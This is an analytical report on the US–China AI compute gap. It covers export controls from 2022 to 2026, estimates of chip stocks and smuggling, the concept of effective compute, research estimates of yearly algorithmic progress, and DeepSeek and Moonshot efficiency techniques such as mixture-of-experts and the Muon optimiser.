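# Algorithmic efficiency and industrial espionage as ways for Chinese AI developers to offset less compute

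## The compute gap and what it means to offset it

Compute is the computing work that goes into training, testing and running AI models. American AI developers have several times as much of it as Chinese ones, in large part because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Chinese developers may get more out of each unit of compute through better algorithms, training methods and data. They may also take know-how from American companies, by stealing secrets or by training their own models on the answers of American ones. Alternatively, they may have more compute than is usually estimated.

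### What compute is and what developers use it for

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Much of what outsiders know about the compute gap comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.

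Because chips vary so much in speed, analysts measure stocks of them in a different unit, the "H100-equivalent", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Peak speed is a rough guide to real performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to the H100 in its specifications, but researchers at DeepSeek put its real performance at 60 percent of the H100's, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

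Developers use compute for training runs, experiments and serving users. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training run sets them. The run begins with pre-training, which adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in a vast body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into a useful assistant. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight.

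Researchers run experiments to find out which ideas work and which of those keep working at larger scale. According to Epoch AI, most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. Companies also have the ongoing expense of inference, which means answering users' questions and carrying out their tasks. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, which covers both training and experiments, and less than a third went to serving customers.

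A developer can move chips between uses, so a shortage in one affects the others. A company that gains many users has fewer chips left to develop its next model, unless it buys more.

### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

Chinese companies have difficulty buying more compute because of US export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the restrictions began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule covering advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rule stopped sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. A second round of restrictions followed in October 2023. From 17 November, sellers also needed a licence to supply firms headquartered in China, wherever those firms operated.

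AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau extended its export controls to this memory and added 140 organisations to its Entity List of parties that American exporters may not supply without a licence (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The effect on Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, appears to have been severe. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have made as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory.

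Since then, US policy has both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also controlled some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration had meanwhile tightened the rules for China, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes, and new limits halted official shipments of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The implementing rule took effect on 15 January 2026, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce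 Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The Bureau still reviews each application case by case.

The two most recent steps concern Chinese companies outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) covers guidance of 31 May 2026, in which the Bureau confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. A Chinese company could not own an advanced American chip in Malaysia without a licence, but it could lawfully rent one from a cloud provider there.

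The Bureau acted against this too, with a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect on the 19th. Under the rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence for advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s at a little under 16,000 units each. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau considers chips sent there unusually likely to end up elsewhere. It rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights.

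### How large the gap is

The available measures of the compute gap range from about 7:1 to more than 25:1 because they are based on different quantities.

Company spending is the most relevant measure for a particular model. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Its figures come from press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two. These cover different periods, so the last row below scales the Chinese figures up to a full year.

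| Compute spending, millions of US dollars | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Zhipu, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Total | 6,800 | 180 | 192 |
| Total at a yearly rate | 6,800 | 240 | 384 |

At yearly rates, Anthropic spent about eleven times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The gap varies widely by use. Anthropic spent nearly forty times as much as the pair on serving users, mostly because it has many more paying customers. On research and development, which improves the next model, it spent roughly seven times as much as the pair, eleven times as much as Zhipu alone and twenty-two times as much as MiniMax alone. Scaling the figures to a full year assumes flat spending, so if the Chinese companies were growing, the true ratios were somewhat lower.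 Neither company is among China's largest holders of chips, and the gap would probably be smaller for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which run big cloud businesses.

American spending has risen steeply since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. A Chinese developer that spends a tenth as much as Anthropic would have to quadruple its budget every year to maintain that ratio. The growth in spending overstates the growth in computing work, however. According to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a report on the company's filing by the Chinese news outlet TMTPost, $5 billion of the quarter's bill was for short-term capacity, at prices well above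 those in multi-year contracts.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, while five American cloud and internet companies owned over 70 percent. But most of the chips in either country are not used to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. A country with a small share can still support one or two strong developers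 if it concentrates its compute, but national shares don't show whether it does.

The most extreme ratios come from chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. McGuire, writing soon after the H200 announcement, reached similar figures with a different method, multiplying each company's published chip specifications by its likely output. Even assuming Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, far more than public estimates supported, he got about 4 percent. These ratios compare new output rather than the stock already in use, and they leave out every Nvidia chip in Chinese hands, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap today but a better guide to its direction. The gap between the largest single sites, which limit how big a training run can be, is already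 wide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, which is the world's largest.

A reasonable estimate is that a leading American developer has about ten times as much compute as a strong Chinese one. Epoch AI uses this figure, though it could easily be off by a factor of two either way. In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively thought that the overall gap had not changed much over the years, but that export controls and the American building boom would probably widen it in the short run.

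### Adding compute

Most of these figures miss some of the compute that Chinese developers use. Smuggled, rented and domestic chips narrow the compute gap, whereas efficiency and espionage help developers do more with the compute they have. Analysts still need to count these chips, because any they overlook make Chinese engineers look more efficient than they are.

Smuggling is the best studied of the three. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reports of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Its estimate including undetected cases has a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China, and a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000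 to several hundred thousand. Both studies extrapolate from known cases, and their wide ranges reflect the uncertainty in doing so. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Counting smuggled chips changes the ownership figures a good deal. The world total at the end of 2025 was around 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's 5 percent, which excludes smuggled chips, was a little over one million. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises it to about 1.7 million. The five big American owners then have about eight times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, down from more than thirteen times. At the top of the smuggling range, they would have close to five times as much.

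Rented capacity is much harder to estimate. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only place the amount Chinese companies might be using remotely between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is as large as the median smuggling estimate. The upper bound would close most of the gap, though nothing suggests that actual use is close to that level. Cloud providers do not publish the figure. One publicly known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated it over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The November 2026 rule should reduce rented capacity, but it came too late to affect Chinese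 models released before it.

Domestic chips are the only source that the national figures already include. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest supplier of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. The pause in Nvidia's official sales helped Huawei a lot. Huawei also benefited somewhat from nearly three million Ascend dies that, according to McGuire, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made for it in 2023 and 2024. Licensed Nvidia H200s could matter more than Huawei's own output. McGuire calculated that importing three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

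### Offsetting its lack

To offset missing compute is to get more capability than a rival does from each unit of it. The useful concept here is effective compute, which is efficiency multiplied by compute:

effective compute = A × C

C is the training compute in FLOP. A is the efficiency of the algorithms and data, measured against a baseline method. If a new technique needs a third of the baseline's compute to get the same result, A is 3. Two developers with the same effective compute should end up with about equally capable models, even if one used far more chips.

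Suppose a leader has ten units of compute, a follower has one, and both start at an efficiency of 1. The gap in effective compute is tenfold. If both adopt a technique that triples efficiency, the leader has 30 units of effective compute and the follower has 3. Both build better models than before, but the gap is still tenfold. If only the follower has the technique, the leader has 10 units and the follower has 3, so the gap falls to about 3.3. Only this second case is an offset, and its size is 3. The remaining gap is the compute gap divided by the offset, so a follower needs an offset of ten to cancel a tenfold gap.

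Much of the public argument about Chinese efficiency leaves out how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls from year to year. A Chinese model that costs a fraction of what an American one cost a year earlier may reflect only progress that both sides have made. Hidden chips also matter, because they change how much of the compute gap a developer has to offset. Suppose a Chinese developer performs as if its effective compute were 3.3 times smaller than the leader's. If the true compute gap is tenfold, its offset is about 3. If smuggling and cloud rental have already cut the gap to fivefold, the offset is only about 1.5.

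An offset can also be smaller than one, which widens the gap. If the leader discovers the tripling technique and keeps it secret, the effective gap grows to thirtyfold. A follower that then steals or reconstructs the technique only brings the gap back to tenfold. Copying what the leader already does can remove a handicap in efficiency, but it cannot by itself make up for missing chips. For that, the follower needs an advantage that does not help the leader equally. This might be a technique the leader lacks, or a shortcut that exists only because the leader has already built a strong model, such as training on that model's outputs or stealing its weights. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes inventing better methods, which is the only route that could put a follower ahead, from copying methods or learning from a rival's models, which mainly help it catch up.

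The formula covers a training run, but copied know-how can also save compute before the run begins. For example, a developer might use 60 of its 100 units of compute for experiments, 20 for its final training run and 20 for serving users. Reliable knowledge of what worked elsewhere might let it skip half the experiments. Moving the 30 freed units to the final run would make that run two and a half times as large, with no new chips or better algorithms. The leader gets no such saving because it had to do those experiments itself. It is uncertain how much compute developers save this way in practice, but Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that the savings are limited.

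## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Training a model of a given ability takes less compute every year, for both American and Chinese developers. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. They differ partly because data are limited and partly because researchers set out to measure different things.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The formula for effective compute contains an efficiency factor, A. When researchers compare a new training method with an old one, they call this factor the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function f:

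performance of the old method with compute C = performance of the new method with compute C / f(C)

"Method" covers everything except compute, including the design of the network and the balance between model size and amount of training text. If f is the same at every scale, it equals A.

It need not have the same value at every scale. In pre-training, the usual yardstick is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, towards a floor that reflects the unpredictability of language itself. Say the loss above that floor is a × C^(−r) for the old method and b × C^(−s) for the new one. Setting the two equal gives

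f(C) = (a/b)^(1/s) × C^(1 − r/s)

If the exponents r and s are equal, C drops out and the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If s is larger than r, the new method has the steeper curve and f grows with C. This scale-dependent gain may be barely noticeable in a small training run and very large in a big one.

Researchers are still finding improvements of both kinds. The network design in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) has a gain of 1.13 to 1.29, with no trend across four scales. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) presents a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) whose gain is about 1.4 and rises with scale. The techniques in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also save proportionally more compute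 in larger runs.

### Estimating the yearly rate

One way to estimate the rate is to pick a test score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a trend line through those models' compute. This method requires few assumptions, but it needs more data than outsiders usually have, because many developers do not disclose their training compute and tests soon become too easy to tell models apart. With only a handful of points on each line, one unusual model can largely determine the estimate. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 244-million-fold fall. Underestimates of a model's compute also distort the trend more than overestimates, because a model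 whose compute is underestimated will look like the new minimum and set the trend.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which became the standard reference. In slightly changed notation, their equation for loss was

L = E + G / (N × x)^α + H / (D × y)^β

E is the floor, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text. G, H, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and x and y measure how efficiently a developer uses weights and text. The group assumed that x and y grow by a constant percentage each year. Using data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, which later authors usually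 round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2- to 6-fold.

The equation gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that some developers have better methods than others, and that they choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If developers with better methods use less data, models trained on small datasets will perform surprisingly well. The fit will then underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which overstates progress. If developers with better methods use more data, the fit will understate progress.

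Whitfill thought it was hard to know whether the estimated rate of progress was too high or too low, but he had one reason to suspect it was too high. Controlled experiments put β, which measures the benefit of more data, at around 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at around 0.04. As a first approximation, this gap would make the estimated growth rate nine times too high, and correcting it would reduce a 2.7-fold yearly gain to about 12 percent. He warned that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset.

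Because few tests stay useful for long, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods at different sizes, so that only compute could explain the differences. This gave a k of 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Together, these figures imply that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

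Only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, with four models each. The Llama 2 data implied that the compute needed for a given capability falls 4-fold a year and the Llama 3.1 data implied 20-fold, with a full range of 1 to 50. The formula also uses the same value of k throughout, so it assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on scale.

The highest estimate in common use is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 60-fold a year. It is the top of the 3- to 60-fold range given in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The figure comes from a 2025 analysis of models released between March 2023 and September 2025, which used an index that averages ten benchmarks and fitted a separate trend line for each of a dozen score levels. A weighted average of the slopes was nearly 60-fold a year, but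 the median was only 16-fold. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

One critic thought the method was unreliable because the individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The critic also suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had distorted the result, since their developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods. Leaving out both models lowered the average to 44-fold a year and did not change the median, so they affected the result only slightly.

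Other criticisms are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also often reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use, where the analysis did not count it. The median is probably the better guide. Even the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall by a factor of about 13 over the following year, but warned that such scores overstate the real rate.

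Epoch AI reviewed most of these estimates, and its best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. It presents this figure as a personal judgement that could easily change. Unlike most of the other estimates, the figure is meant to include post-training, where the first reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a test of general knowledge. That comparison works out at 2- to 5-fold a year, which supports at least the lower part of Epoch AI's range.

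Tadepalli (2026) reached a newer, lower figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, by pooling four estimates. The result was about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli was more interested in inference than in training, and so gave half the weight to the falling cost of running a model at a fixed score. The figure therefore does not directly contradict Epoch AI's. One of the other three inputs, from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, was a gain of just 9 percent a year.

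### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs themselves instead of inferring progress from models that others had released. They started with ablations on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million weights. In these experiments, they undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models, and it relates the words of a passage directly to one another. Its predecessor, the LSTM, processes words in order and updates a running summary as it goes.

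Most of the individual improvements were small. The largest, a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network within a workable range, gave a 1.87-fold gain. A newer optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44 and a newer activation function 1.17. Different schedules for the size of training steps changed the result by less than 5 percent.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the group found a 7.9-fold gain when it compared the complete modern Transformer with the LSTM. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the actual gain was 1.33-fold. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so swapping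 one part at a time exaggerates what each part is worth. Multiplying the savings that a developer such as DeepSeek reports for its separate techniques could overstate the total in the same way.

The gain of 7.9 applies to very small runs, of around 10^15 FLOP. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose to 29. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With these exponents, f in the formula above grows as C^0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A Transformer without the post-2017 changes had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one. Those changes therefore save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale, while the proportion saved by switching from the LSTM to the Transformer grows with scale.

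The other scale-dependent change the group identified was in how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020 was to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 other researchers showed that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from the published formulas instead of measuring it, and found that it is modest in small runs and grows with scale.

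They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total, 2012 to 2023 | about 3,360 |

The total corresponds to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. Because gains multiply, the group measured each one's share on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the same period of research may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

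These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used around 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold over another five orders of magnitude to reach the models of 2023. DeepSeek-R1 took about 300 times more compute than those models. Making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger moves the total to between 485 and 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. Epoch AI adds that the degree of scale dependence could change with scale. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap between them. Still, the Transformer's advantage grew within the range that the group measured, and the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every variation they tried. The existence of large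 scale-dependent gains is therefore more certain than the figure of 88 percent.

Scale dependence also makes it hard to give a single yearly rate. If developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers once and then only trained bigger ones, their efficiency relative to LSTMs would keep rising without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues worked through such a case with ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency gain grew by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stayed at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. Developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over the period, so gains from scale could easily be mistaken for gains that came with time.

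Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the 2024 estimate is mostly an artefact of this kind. Such growth does not help a developer that wants to reach a fixed capability on a fixed budget. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the pattern may not always hold. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up, and a lasting shortage of compute might lead them to methods that suit small ones.

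### Better data or better algorithms

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the later model's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Scale dependence may explain part of this, and better training data may explain more. Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that growth in compute doesn't explain, because most of them come from better data. Early developers trained on barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic text with other models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

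Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss is not comparable between datasets, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data alone raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes alone raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 44-fold, so here too the gains from data and recipes overlapped.

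The result may not carry over to large models. Large models can absorb poor text better than small ones, which have no capacity to spare, and a developer that filters too strictly will run out of text. Many newer recipes were designed to keep very large runs stable or to handle long documents, and those benefits hardly show at 10^19 FLOP. Both points suggest the experiment undervalues recipes. On the other hand, it left out the expert-written and synthetic data that leading companies use. It also left out post-training, so total progress has probably been faster than 1.57-fold.

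A cruder comparison gives a similar rate. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, can now train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes attributes a factor of about 6 in this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. That leaves 100-fold in seven years, or a little under 2-fold a year. He guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, better learning algorithms 5, and software better fitted to the hardware 2.5. He thinks core algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018.

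Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the current rate at about fourfold a year and attributes it to many separate discoveries. Byrnes suspects Amodei is counting some hardware gains twice, though he admits Amodei knows far more than he does about training models. Epoch AI thinks data and scale dependence each explain only part of the progress. Capabilities kept improving in 2025, for instance, without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

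If data accounts for the larger part of the efficiency gains, who benefits depends on where the data comes from. A public dataset helps Chinese and American developers equally, while privately commissioned data helps only the company that has it. Good synthetic data takes a strong model to produce.

### Progress at the frontier and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a model that somebody else has already built. There are good reasons for it to be faster than progress at the frontier, where developers use better methods to go beyond the best existing model. A follower knows that the goal is within reach, and it may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also train on the stronger model's outputs. Compute figures for the follower's model usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so learning from it appears as a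 large gain in efficiency.

Catch-up progress is also easier to measure, since the models that need less compute already exist and anyone can test them. Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how well old methods would work with today's compute. Nobody has trained a model with GPT-2's methods on that much compute, so researchers have to extrapolate from small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

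Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall roughly 40-fold a year, but both models were among the most efficient of their time and are not typical.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match today's best model once the requirement has fallen tenfold, or sooner if its own budget grows. The wait depends heavily on which estimate is right:

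| Estimate | Yearly fall | Months for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han: public data and recipes, small runs | 1.57-fold | 61 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 28 |
| Ho and colleagues: combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 15 |
| Epoch AI: best guess, with post-training | 10-fold | 12 |
| Lines through the cheapest models, 2023 to 2025: median | 16-fold | 10 |
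| The same lines: weighted average | nearly 60-fold | 7 |

The slowest estimated rates leave out post-training and most of what a follower can learn from stronger models, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a Chinese developer can catch up. A better working estimate, though a very uncertain one, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls ten-fold a year or somewhat faster. At a ten-fold rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about a year, even if its methods were no better than the leader's.

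## What Chinese developers' own efficiency techniques have saved

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, publish unusually detailed reports on how they build their models. Some of their techniques reduce the calculations needed for training. Others keep the chips busier or make the finished model cheaper to run. Only the first kind raises A in the formula for effective compute. Keeping chips busier gives a developer more FLOP from the same hardware, which helps make up for having fewer chips but not for having fewer FLOP.

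### Many small experts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. A "dense" model uses every weight to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides the feed-forward network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts that score highest for it. The weights used to process a token are called active parameters, and the compute needed for training depends mainly on how many there are.

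*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces this design to Google's GShard translation model of 2020 and notes that the language model Mixtral used it in January 2024. DeepSeek's contribution was to use many small experts instead of a few large ones, so the router can choose a more specific combination for each token. It also added shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same basics. In January 2024 DeepSeek reported that a 16-billion-parameter model of this kind matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40 percent of the calculations.

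The saving in chip time is smaller than the saving in calculations. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, has 21 billion active parameters, against 67 billion in the company's earlier dense model, so it needs 69 percent fewer calculations per token. DeepSeek measured a saving of only 42.5 percent in chip time for training, from 300,600 to 172,800 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) per trillion tokens. The saving is smaller because the experts sit on different chips, which lose time sending tokens back and forth.

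Developers also lose time when the router overuses a few experts, because the chips that hold the others stand idle. They usually penalise uneven routing during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their answers get.

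Newer models activate a smaller share of their weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5 percent. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters, or about 3 percent. The chips still need enough memory to hold all the experts.

### The Muon optimiser

AdamW, the usual optimiser, sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately, whereas Muon handles a whole matrix of weights at once. Any proposed change to a matrix can be written as U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ lists the size of the change in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces the proposed change with U Vᵀ, which is equally large in all of those directions, so a few of them no longer dominate. Computing U Vᵀ exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with several rounds of matrix multiplication.

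Keller Jordan, who later joined OpenAI, introduced the Muon optimiser with colleagues in 2024 and tried it on small models. Moonshot then scaled it up and reported in February 2025 that Muon needed only about 52 percent of the training compute that AdamW did to reach the same loss, a 1.9-fold gain. That is probably near the top of the plausible range. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., Stanford, 2025) compared optimisers tuned with equal care and found gains of about 1.4-fold in models with 100 million weights and only 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion.

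At the scale of Kimi K2, Muon also made attention scores grow until training became unstable. Moonshot fixed this with a rule that shrinks the responsible weights whenever the scores pass a limit, and it then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. *Dion3* (2026) attributes the success partly to circumstances: K2's small experts kept the matrices small, Moonshot's way of dividing work between chips suited Muon, and the software of the time happened to store the weights in a convenient layout that later versions dropped. DeepSeek still adopted Muon for most of the weights in its V4 models.

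Moonshot's next model, K3, combines several such changes. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, activating 16 of its 896 experts. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports an overall improvement in "scaling efficiency" of about 2.5-fold over K2. This figure reflects better data and training recipes as well as two new designs for passing information through the network, so it does not show how much each contributed.

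### Getting more work out of each chip

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the first export controls. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

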